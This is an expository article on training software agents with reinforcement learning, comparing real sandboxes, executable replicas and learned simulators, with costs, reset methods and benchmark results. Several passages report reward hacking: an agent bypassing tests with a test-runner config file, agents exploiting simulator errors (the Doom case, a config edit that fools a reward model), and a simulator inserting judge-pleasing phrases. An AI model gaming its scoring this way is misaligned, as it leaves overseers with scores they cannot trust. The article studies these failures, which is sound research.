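# Do cheap real sandboxes make learned simulators and pessimism unnecessary for software agents?

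## Background on sandboxes, learned simulators and pessimism

A software agent is a language model that works through tasks on a computer by itself, reading files, running commands, calling tools and filling in web forms. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. Every attempt needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions. For code, that environment can be an isolated container on a server, where the commands really run, or a second language model that predicts what the commands would have printed.

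Containers now take little time and computing power to start, wipe and copy, so agents may no longer need to train on a learned simulator's predictions. They may also no longer need pessimism, the family of safeguards meant to stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in those predictions. The opposing view is that much of what agents do cannot happen inside a container.

A single task can include both steps that the trainer can undo and steps that it can't. Suppose an agent receives a bug report about an open-source library that reads dates wrongly. It fixes the code, runs the library's tests, and publishes the corrected version to the public index from which other programmers install it. The agent can do the edit and the tests in a container, which the trainer can then delete to start over. But strangers may install the new version within minutes, and deleting the container doesn't undo that.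 A change like this, outside the state that the trainer can reset, is a side effect.

### The training loop

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and divides training into three stages: rollout, reward and policy update.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final score. It proceeds in turns, which *ECHO* (2026) describes for agents that work in a terminal. In each turn, the agent writes an action, and the program around the model extracts the command, runs it in the container and appends the terminal's output to the transcript as the next observation. The agent reads the whole transcript before writing its next action. The container keeps its state throughout the rollout, so a package the agent installs at turn three is still there at turn ten.

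The reward stage gives the finished attempt a numerical score. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sandman* that the trainer at Amazon extracts the agent's patch (the difference between the edited files and the originals), applies it in a separate sandbox built from the same image, and runs the tests there. For the date bug, the score might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The last stage adjusts the parameters of the policy, meaning the model in its role of choosing the next action.

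A single score carries little information, since a pass may mean a skilful agent or an easy bug. Older methods therefore train a second model, a value function, to estimate what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used in most of the work discussed here, instead samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other, as *Mosaic* (2026) explains. If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, the average score is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets roughly +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. It then assigns each rollout's result to every action in that rollout. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the scores provide no learning signal.

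This comparison is fair only when the eight attempts begin from the same state. If the third attempt started in a container where the second had already repaired the file, it would pass because of the second attempt's work. Group-based training therefore needs many identical, fresh environments, often at the same time. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs over two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. At DeepSeek, a single job may request up to 32,000 at once.

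A rollout can start partway through a task if the trainer has a snapshot, which is a saved state of a sandbox that the trainer can restore or copy. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves snapshots during a rollout, restores each one several times and lets the agent try different continuations. Because these continuations share everything up to the snapshot, differences in their scores reflect what the agent did afterwards. This can't be done on someone else's website, because the trainer can't save and restore the site's state.

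### Four sources of experience

A *real sandbox* is an isolated container or virtual machine that actually runs the agent's commands, such as the command to run the library's tests. The trainer can reset its state.

An *executable replica* is a working copy or imitation of a website or application, written in code and backed by its own database, which the trainer can also reset. WebShop, one of the environments that He and colleagues use, is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million products. A replica of the package index would let the agent practise publishing without anyone outside receiving the package. However, replicas take work to make. *EnvACE* (2026) describes fixed executable environments as well grounded but costly to build and scale.

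A *learned simulator* is a model, usually a language model, that predicts what the environment would return instead of running the action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, does this for seven kinds of environment, including terminals. The simulator receives a description of the machine (operating system, installed packages, free disk space), the history so far and the agent's latest command, and it writes the output it expects. One sample prompt describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk and a large package installation that should download normally and then fail for lack of space. The simulator writes the resulting error message without filling a real disk.

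Such a simulator makes two kinds of prediction, and *SWE-World* (2026) uses a separate model for each. The transition model predicts the response to each action, and the reward model predicts at the end whether the patch would pass the tests. Together they replace Docker, the usual container software, throughout training.

Many researchers call a learned simulator a "world model", and some use the term more broadly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to language models that predict a transition and to programs, written by language models, that execute one. The two fail in different ways, because a program's rules are fixed and a programmer can inspect them, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same command when the surrounding wording changes. The programs count as executable replicas.

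A *live environment* is a website or service that someone else runs, that real people use, and that the trainer cannot reset. According to *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), interaction with these environments is slow and expensive, an agent may wrongly submit, delete or send something, and online services are hard to copy in batches. Published comparisons of "real" with "simulated" training need some care, because "real" can also include environments that the trainer can reset. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, counts both an actual search engine and a running terminal as real-environment training, although the trainer can reset only the terminal.

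| Source | Fidelity | Reset | Cost per step | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sandbox | Real execution, but verdicts can change with network access and other settings | Yes, from a fresh image or a snapshot | Milliseconds of overhead plus the command's own running time; memory stays reserved between steps | None outside, provided the trainer blocks outgoing traffic |
| Executable replica | Exact for the behaviour its programmers copied, absent for the rest | Yes, by restoring the database | Low to run, high to build | Stay in the replica's database |
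| Learned simulator | Varies; weakest on actions rare in its training data | Yes, by starting a new transcript | Usually one language-model call | None |
| Live environment | The real thing, though it may change from day to day | No | Network delay, and few copies to run in parallel | Real orders, messages and deletions |

Real execution is not completely reliable. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, under different execution conditions. Fifteen patches received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. These patches are known to be correct, so training with the wrong settings would have penalized an agent for correct work. Resetting a sandbox can also be incomplete, because the obvious commands for restoring a code repository, *git reset* and *git clean*, leave other changes in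 place, such as packages that the tests installed elsewhere on the system.

Simulating an environment with a model isn't necessarily cheaper than running the real one, either. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measures a simulator for web tasks that calls a language model at every step. It matched the state of a reference execution 97.1% of the time, the best of the four designs compared, but it was also the slowest and needed 17.8 model calls and 22,400 tokens per episode. By comparison, the median overhead of a command in Amazon's sandboxes was 2 milliseconds. In two groups of production runs, those sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their time waiting for the agent's next action. Replacing the sandbox with a simulator can only shorten the remaining time, and it adds a second model's response time to every turn. The Qwen team concede this in a heading that describes the purpose of simulation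 as "Not for Cost Reduction". They argue for it on the grounds of variety, control and actions that nobody can safely execute.

### Why agents drift towards a simulator's errors

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it favors behavior that the simulator mistakenly scores too high. If overly generous and overly harsh mistakes affected training equally, they would mostly slow learning down.

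Suppose the eight attempts at the date bug run in a learned simulator instead of the container. One rollout repairs the date parser. Another leaves the bug alone and edits a configuration file in a way that was rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model wrongly predicts that the tests pass. Both rollouts receive +1.73. The repair only helps with this bug, but the configuration edit may earn a pass on every task where the reward model makes the same mistake, so the habit can spread faster than any legitimate skill. This is called simulator exploitation, where an agent learns behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, and it can happen without any intention to cheat.

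The problem gets worse as training continues, because a simulator is most accurate on the kinds of action that fill its training data, and training keeps changing what the agent does. The agent reaches states that the simulator never learned, where the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment. Li and colleagues call this "hallucination drift". More training does not fix this. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a systematic error in the training signal limits improvement, however many more steps are run. The paper's remedy is to keep collecting a small number of real results during training and use them to correct the simulator's predictions.

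In the classic demonstration of an agent exploiting a learned simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a Doom scenario where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what happens next, then trained a very small agent entirely inside the predictions. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game.

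Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the simulator put into its predictions. At the lowest setting, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, and the agent averaged 2,086 steps in simulation. In the real game it scored 193, slightly worse than the 210 of random play. At a much higher setting, the simulated score fell to 918 and the real one rose to 1,092. Choosing between the two agents by simulated score would therefore have selected the one that did worse in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The case applies only partly to language models, because the Doom agent could read the simulator's internal state, which made exploitation easier. A software agent normally sees only the text the simulator prints.

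Agents can also cheat in a real sandbox. One of Amazon's earlier agents bypassed the tests with a file that configures the Python test runner, and the trainer now strips such files from the patch before grading. The commands really ran and the flaw was in the scoring, so pessimism about predicted output would not have caught it.

### What pessimism is for

Pessimism means valuing a plan below the simulator's estimate where real data give that estimate poor support. The idea comes largely from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the model must not predict unfounded high rewards in regions its data do not cover. *MOReL* (2020), an early pessimistic method, lets the agent improve on the recorded behaviour where the model predicts well and keeps it from drifting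 into states where the model predicts poorly. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward, and the penalty grows with the model's estimated error.

A common way to estimate that error is to train several models on the same records and compare their predictions, which should differ more where data are scarce. Suppose the simulator for the date bug has learned from thousands of test runs but only a handful of publications to the package index. A pessimistic trainer would mostly trust its predicted test results and mark down any plan whose score depends on how the index responds.

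That caution lowers the value of sound but untried plans along with fraudulent ones. It can also fail outright, because if all the models make the same error about the index, their predictions agree and the penalty is small where the trainer needs it.

### How much an error matters

Whether a simulator's mistake does harm depends on whether the trainer keeps the policy learned in it or only the training procedure. Nan Jiang, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Illinois, distinguishes these two uses in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025). A "digital twin" is a near one-to-one copy of a particular system. The agent trains in the twin and the resulting policy is deployed on the real system, so a mistake in the twin can become a mistake in deployment. A "vibe simulator" captures only the essential dynamics and is used to test whether the whole procedure works, from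 collecting data to final evaluation. The trainer then discards the policy from the simulator and runs the procedure again on real data.

Jiang came to the distinction through a misunderstanding. He suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and his collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator had a twin in mind, while Jiang wanted a crude simulator to find faults in the method.

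The two roles also differ in whether a trainer may reset the environment. A trainer can freely return a twin to earlier states, because the twin is meant to escape the constraints of the real system. A vibe simulator has to reproduce those constraints, or it tests a procedure that nobody could carry out. A container for the date bug is close to a twin of the machines on which such an agent will later work, so restoring snapshots is fair. An agent that must learn on a live website can't use a method that depends on snapshots, because it can't return the site to an earlier state.

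Much recent work on language-model simulators fits neither role neatly. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a simulator called DreamGym and argue that training needs diverse, informative and causally sound experience, but not a perfectly realistic environment. DreamGym therefore resembles a vibe simulator, except that they keep the policy trained in it. The agent either trains on synthetic experience alone or practises in DreamGym and then continues in the real environment. Jiang's table has no column for this kind of practice, and the two versions carry different risks. Suppose DreamGym had taught the agent that the package index accepts a second upload under an old version number. Further training against a faithful replica of the index could correct the habit, if the tasks there included a repeat upload. Without that training,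 the agent would still have the habit when it used the real index.

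## The case that real sandboxes are enough

For work that fits inside a container, the argument against learned simulators has three premises:

1. Real execution makes no prediction errors. When the agent runs the date library's tests, the output comes from the tests themselves.
2. Real execution is cheap compared with the rest of training.
3. A trainer can reset a sandbox, or copy it in the middle of a task, and get back exactly the state it had.

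If all three hold, a learned simulator adds errors without saving anything. Pessimism is also unnecessary, because it lowers predicted rewards, and these rewards come from running the tests.

The first premise holds for what a command prints, but real runs still go wrong. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei training framework that connects existing coding agents to reinforcement learning. The team discarded between 2.4 and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent program, because of timeouts and failed set-ups. A trainer can see that a container has crashed and exclude that attempt, whereas a simulator's wrong prediction looks like any other output. Some real faults are harder to spot. In about 2.5% of the tasks the team audited, the grading script applied the reference patch itself, so the score didn't depend on the agent's work. The team removed these tasks.

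The second premise is less obvious, because containers for thousands of different tasks can take up a lot of disk space. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-Gym, an early collection of about 2,400 coding tasks, kept a separate container image for each task and needed 6 TB. Several changes have since reduced the space needed, and DeepSeek's platform uses most of them.

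### How sandboxes became cheap

Sandboxes provide different levels of isolation. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, and it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers start fast and many fit on one machine, but a command that crashes the kernel takes down every container that shares it, and DeepSeek's agents have crashed kernels by accident. A microVM boots its own small Linux kernel, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer and can run Android or graphical software, but it uses the most resources. DSec, the platform that Huang and colleagues describe, offers all three, plus a pool of ready-made containers for short jobs that keep no state. Most tasks run in containers or microVMs and so avoid the overhead of a full virtual machine.

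The next saving comes from storing the software in separate parts. A coding task needs an operating system with its programming languages, a repository with its dependencies, and the agent's own tools. If one image holds all three, updating a single tool means rebuilding every image that contains it. In one week DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base systems and 102,171 repositories, and the platform as a whole used 103 toolkits, so combined images would need constant rebuilding. DSec instead stores the three parts as separate read-only layers and stacks them when a sandbox starts. Linux's overlay file system presents the stack as one directory tree and puts the agent's changes in a private writable layer on top.

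Layers also explain why resetting takes few resources. Eight attempts at the date bug can share one copy of Python and one copy of the library, and each attempt adds only the few files it has edited. To reset the sandbox's files, the trainer deletes the top layer.

The layers still have to reach the machine that runs the sandbox. Keeping recent images on local disks helps little, because the files in use during that week came to more than 130 TB, far more than one machine can store, and half of the container images served three or fewer sandboxes within a job. But a sandbox reads only a small part of its image, from 4.2% for JavaScript projects to 13.3% for Go in DeepSeek's samples. DSec therefore copies only the index of files to the local disk and fetches a file's contents from shared storage when a program opens the file.

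Sandboxes use little processor time because they mostly wait for the model. Averaged over their lifetime, about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. The platform can therefore allocate the same processor to many sandboxes at once, which engineers call overcommitting. Single machines have run stably with 3,200 containers, or roughly 17 per core, since a machine in this cluster has about 190 cores.

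Memory is harder to share, because an idle sandbox keeps its programs and cached files. The typical DeepSeek sandbox lives for 15 to 17 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. DSec lets microVMs on the same machine share one cached copy of common files, and it takes back memory that a sandbox has stopped using. If a training job loses its GPUs to another job, the platform freezes the job's sandboxes and moves their memory to disk until the next command arrives. (Earlier versions also had to replay a log of past commands to get the agent back in step.)

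Huang and colleagues tested these measures one by one on ten machines separate from the production system:

| Measure | Workload | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching image data on demand | 8,192 containers in one burst | Over 60 minutes to finish | About 35 minutes |
| Mounting shared layers instead of unpacking an archive in each sandbox | A recorded sequence of agent commands | 79 minutes | 45 minutes |
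| Sharing cached files between microVMs | Agent training | Baseline peak memory | 40.2% lower peak |
| Reclaiming idle memory | Agent training | Baseline memory use over time | 21.2% lower |
| Protecting urgent work from background work on the same core | A chess-playing agent, with background work filling half the machine | Each step 45.2% slower | Each step 17.3% slower |

On-demand loading was about as fast as having every image already on the local disk, so faster loading would gain little. In the chess test, however, a crowded machine slowed each step by a sixth even with the protection switched on, and an agent with a fixed time per move could lose because other jobs on the machine were busy. The measures that make real execution cheap can therefore make it less exact, at least where timing matters. Most bug-fixing tasks have generous time limits and would not be affected.

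### What one sandbox costs

One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines, with a total of 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. On a typical day it runs about 3 million sandboxes, with up to 380,000 open at once. It can create more than 5,000 per second, fast enough to create a whole day's sandboxes in ten minutes. That speed reflects uneven demand, since training jobs request thousands of sandboxes at a time and then stop for a while.

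These figures give a rough processor cost:

30,000 cores × 24 hours = 720,000 core-hours per day

720,000 core-hours ÷ 3,000,000 sandboxes = 0.24 core-hours per sandbox

The average sandbox's share of the total capacity is one core for about 14 minutes, which costs about one cent at an assumed price of 4 cents per core-hour. That share includes idle time, so the actual computing time per sandbox is shorter.

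The sum omits memory, though, and 250 TB spread over 380,000 sandboxes is only about 0.66 GB each, so memory may well run out before processor time does. It also omits the petabytes of stored layers, the separate servers that hold them, and the 200 rented cloud machines that take some of the load at peak times. Nor does it include the engineering work behind the system, for which the only indication here is that the DSec paper has more than a hundred authors.

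The largest omitted cost is probably GPU time. In Du and colleagues' runs, the part of the system that updates the model spent 41% of training time with one agent program, and 66% with another, waiting for attempts to finish. Idle time on an expensive GPU can cost far more than the sandbox.

But the sandbox usually causes little of the waiting. Across 3,699 attempts that averaged 920 seconds, sandbox setup took 22 seconds, the final tests took 36, and the agent's own work took 840. Those 840 seconds include both the model's writing and the commands it ran, but the idle times at Amazon, given earlier, suggest that most of that time went to writing.

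A simulator could save some of the rest only by responding faster than the container, and on most commands it would be slower. Yuan and colleagues timed ordinary Docker containers at about 0.22 seconds per step, including communication and execution. In that time, a language model that writes 100 tokens per second (again an assumption) produces 22 tokens, about one line of terminal output, and it needs a GPU to do it.

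A learned simulator could still be faster for slow commands. In the same container runs, nearly one command per attempt hit the 60-second time limit. A model that correctly predicted the result of a long build in five seconds would save most of that minute. The second premise is therefore well supported for ordinary commands, such as reading files and running short tests, but much less so for builds and test suites that run for minutes or hours.

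### Copying a sandbox in the middle of a task

A text-based simulator makes it easy to try two continuations from the same point, because the trainer only has to copy the transcript and ask for another response. A real sandbox also has files, installed packages and half-finished builds, so copying only the transcript would leave the agent remembering work that its machine doesn't contain. Snapshots remove this disadvantage by letting the trainer copy the machine's state along with the transcript.

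Sandbox copies matter most on long tasks. Suppose an agent working on the date bug spends twenty turns installing dependencies and finding the parser, then edits the wrong function at turn 21. If it starts over, it has to repeat those twenty turns and may make the same mistake again. With a copy of the sandbox from turn 20, it can retry the edit immediately.

He and colleagues' Branching Policy Optimization, introduced earlier, takes snapshots at a few steps where the model's own probabilities show that it is unsure what to do next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, object that an agent can be confident and wrong, so the useful turn may have no snapshot. Their system saves one after every turn, in the following way:

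1. Each attempt runs in its own microVM. After every turn, the system saves the parts of the disk that have changed, together with the transcript up to that point.
2. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the transcript and the test results. It picks a turn to go back to and writes a new action to take from there.
3. The system starts a new microVM from the saved disk and runs the new action. The agent then carries on as normal, and the tests grade the result.

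The snapshots stay small because they save the disk but not memory. This works because Liu and colleagues don't let the agent leave programs running between turns. If the agent had started a database server at turn 5, restoring a snapshot from turn 20 would bring back the server's files but not the running server. DSec can also save a microVM's memory, but doing that at every turn of a long task would take far more storage. So the third premise is true of files, but it is true of running programs only if trainers store the larger snapshots.

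On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% with one attempt and 68.1% with four fresh attempts at each. With SPROUT it solved 85.8% and used less than half as many tokens as the four fresh attempts. In a separate comparison with the same model, going back eight times for one continuation each solved 91.2% of the tasks, while launching eight continuations together solved 76.1%, because each continuation could use the previous one's test results. The continuations have to run one after another, so longer waits may offset some of the token savings.

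The paper's ablation suggests that snapshots account for little of this gain. When the agent returned to the chosen snapshot without the newly written action, it solved only 49.6% of the tasks. That is better than a single attempt but well below four fresh ones, although it used fewer tokens. The written action draws on detailed results from tests that the agent doesn't normally see, and the four fresh attempts had no such help. Snapshots reduced the compute needed to try these hints. Neither of the paper's two ablations gives the same hints to an attempt that starts from the beginning, so they don't show how well the hints would work alone.

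Training shows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on groups of eight attempts: two from the beginning and three continuations of each. If both of the first two failed, the continuations began with a written action. Otherwise, the agent simply resumed from a snapshot. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on eight fresh attempts:

| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
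|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Hours per training step | – | 3.77 | 2.28 |

Ordinary training in real sandboxes (middle column) made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. An exact environment guarantees accurate scores, but the model may still learn little from them, or learn habits that don't carry over to other tasks.

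Another way to reduce real execution is to reuse its results. TVCache, a system by Kumar and colleagues, stores the output of each tool call along with the calls that came before it. A later attempt that makes the same calls in the same order gets the stored output without running anything. This resembles a simulator that returns an output only for the exact cases it has recorded, so it needs no pessimism.

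Caching is difficult because agents seldom repeat themselves exactly. Liu and colleagues tried TVCache on 248 attempts and found a reusable state in 8 of them. Small differences in how the agent typed a long command were enough to prevent a match. Comparing every file in the workspace instead found 91 matches, but each check took 79 milliseconds, a third of the time an ordinary command takes. Their own faster method found 35. Liu and colleagues developed a rival system, and TVCache might do better on other workloads. Still, rerunning an ordinary command takes a fraction of a second, so caching saves little time except on long installations and builds.

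### Whether small teams can do the same

One objection is that only companies like DeepSeek can do this. A university group doesn't have a 160-machine cluster or a hundred engineers to run it.

It also doesn't need 3 million sandboxes a day. Liu and colleagues used 256 attempts per training update, on eight GPUs. Yuan and colleagues used 128 at a time and limited the sandboxes to 32 processor cores. At this scale, the usual obstacles are disk space, slow set-up and lack of permission to run containers on a shared university machine.

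SWE-MiniSandbox deals with these by not using containers. It gives each attempt a private directory and hides the rest of the file system with two standard Linux features. A mount namespace gives a process its own arrangement of disks and folders, and *chroot* makes one folder look like the top of the file system. Most Python projects need only their own set of packages, so the system stores those packages, typically about 100 MB per environment, and shares the Python installation between tasks. It keeps the packages in compressed archives and limits how many it unpacks at once, because the disk would otherwise become the bottleneck.

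Storage for SWE-smith, whose 50,000 tasks already share images, fell from 295 GB to 13.5 GB, about 5% of its original size. Storage for SWE-bench Verified fell from 605 GB to 89 GB, about 15% of its original size. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of 90. After reinforcement learning, models trained this way had SWE-bench Verified scores within 0.6 percentage points of those trained in Docker, a difference of at most three tasks out of 500.

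Working without containers reduces coverage. Yuan and colleagues kept the roughly 20,000 SWE-smith tasks that worked after a default installation and dropped the rest, which may include projects that need a particular database or system library. They recommend containers for tasks with strict system requirements. The remaining 20,000 tasks are plenty for a small group that wants to train on Python bugs.

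Groups that can run containers have an easier time, because public software can do much of what DSec does. LEGO-RL uses Docker or Kubernetes with Nydus, an open-source tool that fetches image data on demand. Its simplest change saved the most time. Building each task's image in advance, instead of when the attempt starts, cut the median set-up time from 36 seconds to 1. Fetching data on demand then made a first start 1.7 times faster at the median and 23 times faster in the worst case.

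Real sandboxes are still slow in the worst cases. The median final test run took 4 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 minutes. If the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch, one slow test delays the whole batch. Du and colleagues set a separate time limit for each stage and start new attempts as soon as old ones finish. In a 7.5-hour comparison, this method completed seven training steps, while the conventional one completed three. The two runs used GPUs of different speeds. After correcting for that, Du and colleagues estimate that better scheduling cut the time per step from 1.9 hours to 1.0, without using predicted outputs.

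A small team could also use a model that someone else has trained. Du and colleagues tested the KwaiKAT team's KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev on SWE-bench Verified with three agent programs. It scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the model it was built from in Claude Code and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. They couldn't isolate the cause, but the result suggests that skills learned with one set of tools may not transfer to another, so a team with its own agent program may have to do its own training.

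*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small team's attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in Docker containers. The first run collapsed within 30 steps, and the model's answers shrank to about four tokens. Verma repeatedly revised the method until a run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model still solved no more bugs than it had at the start.

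Verma's list of causes starts with the rarity of success, since only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Next come bonus rewards for mere activity (such as running commands and producing output), then a model too small for the task. The list also includes the small number of tasks, but not containers. This is one person's diagnosis of a handful of runs, but the arithmetic supports the first cause. If 5% of attempts succeed, at least 66% of groups of eight will contain no success (0.95^8), and a group where every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal.

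A learned simulator that correctly predicted the same test results would produce the same empty groups. Verma's failure is therefore no reason for a small team to replace its containers, though it may be a reason to want easier tasks, which a simulator might provide. Verma proposes having a stronger model guide the smaller one token by token, in simpler environments that still run real commands, but hadn't yet shown that this works for the bug-fixing agent.

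Du and colleagues instead looked for tasks of the right difficulty. They had a model attempt each of 21,681 tasks four times and kept 2,699 that it solved at least once but not every time. With training sets of equal size, a model trained on filtered tasks improved a lot, while one trained on unfiltered tasks ended where it began.

Such a search takes about 87,000 attempts, more than the roughly 65,000 in the three passes of training that followed. At DeepSeek's rate of processor use, the sandboxes for the search would need about 21,000 core-hours, or around $830 at the price assumed above. A team that packs its sandboxes less densely than DeepSeek would pay more. The larger expense is likely to be the language model, which has to write all 87,000 attempts whether the commands run in a container or in a simulator. Du and colleagues have published their list of 2,699 tasks, so other teams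 can skip the search if their model is about as strong. For a much weaker model, most of the list could be as hopeless as Verma's 280 tasks were.

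## The case that learned simulators are still needed

Cheap containers help only with tasks that can run inside them, and many actions that developers want agents to learn take days, cost money or affect other people. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that such actions are the main reason for learned simulators. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents in games, competition mathematics and competitive programming, Yang points out, where each attempt takes almost no time or money. It hasn't yet done so for household robots or machine-learning engineering, and Yang attributes this to how slow or expensive the actions are. In machine-learning engineering, a single action can be a training run that lasts days.

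Under Yang's proposal, the agent practises mostly in a learned simulator, which also predicts what tasks people are likely to set. The agent acts in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and check what it has learned. The trainer uses each real result both to improve the agent and to correct the simulator. This follows Dyna, a 1991 algorithm that mixes real experience with practice in a learned model. Researchers have mostly used Dyna on one task at a time, whereas Yang wants one simulator to serve many tasks. Yang also wants the simulator to predict how long each action takes, so that an agent could try quick experiments before slow ones.

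Yang rejects the usual alternatives to learned simulators. Agents that copy expert demonstrations cope badly with unfamiliar situations, hand-written simulators leave out too much of the real world, and offline reinforcement learning needs pessimism and is hard to tune. But Yang's own proposal also needs pessimism, because its simulator learns from records too. The trainer can go back for missing data, but collecting it is expensive in the domains Yang has in mind. Yang acknowledges that science and engineering lack the data to train such a simulator, and that there is no settled way to prevent overconfident predictions.

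For software agents, the argument doesn't apply to ordinary bug fixing, since Yang counts competitive programming among the tasks where agents have succeeded cheaply. It does apply to slow jobs inside a container, where a late score also disrupts the training algorithm, and to actions on live accounts, where an agent could move someone's money. But safety is a reason to practise on any imitation, not only a learned one. Yang suggests, for example, generating an executable copy of an application in HTML and JavaScript. However, Yang objects that programmers can't reproduce a complicated site's logic without its source code. A learned simulator doesn't have that code either, and Yang warns that its version of payment processing, for instance, would only be approximate.

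### A simulator for seven kinds of environment

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, the Qwen team argues that a simulator can imitate a new environment from a written description, without anyone setting up the software, and that a trainer can specify what should go wrong in the simulation. If the team is right, simulation could be worth using even where containers cost nothing.

The simulator comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It covers terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, websites, desktop operating systems and calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. For phones, websites and desktops, it uses text descriptions of the screen instead of images.

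Its training data include more than 10 million recorded interactions between agents and real environments. The team's own sandboxes, virtual machines and tool servers supplied many of these, and the rest came from public recordings and from earlier work on Qwen's agents. Training then had three stages:

1. *Continual pre-training.* The model reads the recordings and learns to write the environment's side of each exchange. It also reads professional texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because imitating a hospital's records system takes some medical knowledge. Many tool responses just repeat the request, so the training skips most of that text.
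2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learns to reason about what an action will do before predicting the output. The team used 7,094 worked examples for this, each the best of three attempts by a general-purpose model.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model predicts the next output for about 92,000 recorded histories. A second language model marks each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The marks and the checks count in a ratio of nine to one.

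During the third stage, the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team limited this with the programmatic checks and by requiring an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed. This adds to the risk of simulator exploitation described earlier, because an agent may train on outputs that the simulator has learned to make convincing to a judge.

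### Failures on request

Real services fail rarely and at unpredictable times, so an agent may finish training without encountering the failures that matter most. For example, the agent with the date bug might upload its corrected library and lose the connection before the package index confirms the upload. It should then check whether the index has the new version before trying again. A trainer can describe this situation to a learned simulator in one sentence and have it occur in every attempt.

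The Qwen team tested this kind of control on agents that use MCP tools. They collected successful attempts from real tool servers and turned each into a prompt for the simulator. The prompt described the starting state and the hidden data behind it, and it could add instructions such as returning an occasional error, splitting results over several pages or completing only part of a batch. A 35-billion-parameter agent trained in the simulator and then took its tests in real environments:

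| Benchmark | Before training | Simulation without control instructions | Simulation with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (tasks across 32 applications) | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark (127 multi-step tasks) | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

Simulation alone did little, and the instructions account for most of the gain. But besides calling for failures, the instructions gave the simulator the correct response formats and the final state that a successful attempt should reach. The team says the uncontrolled simulator failed because it had too little information to respond faithfully. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information, and the experiment did not test that information without the failures.

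Trainers can also cause failures in a real sandbox. The sample prompt described earlier specifies a simulated disk with 2 GB free, but a container with a 2 GB limit would actually run out of space and produce the exact error message. A small program between the agent and a service can drop one request in ten. These methods suit mechanical faults, but a learned simulator has a clearer advantage when the failure has to fit the conversation, such as a search result that names the right product but omits the price the agent needs. Writing such cases by hand for every service would take a lot of work.

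### Comparisons with real training

The Qwen team's search experiment uses 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One world contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands and invented models. The simulator acts as each world's search engine, and database queries supply the correct answers to the questions the agent is given. The agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It is also unlikely to mistake an invented fact for a real one later, which could happen if the simulator made up results about existing companies.

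The agent then took WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve filling in tables with information from the real web. Its score for individual table entries, which rewards both completeness and accuracy, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The 397-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

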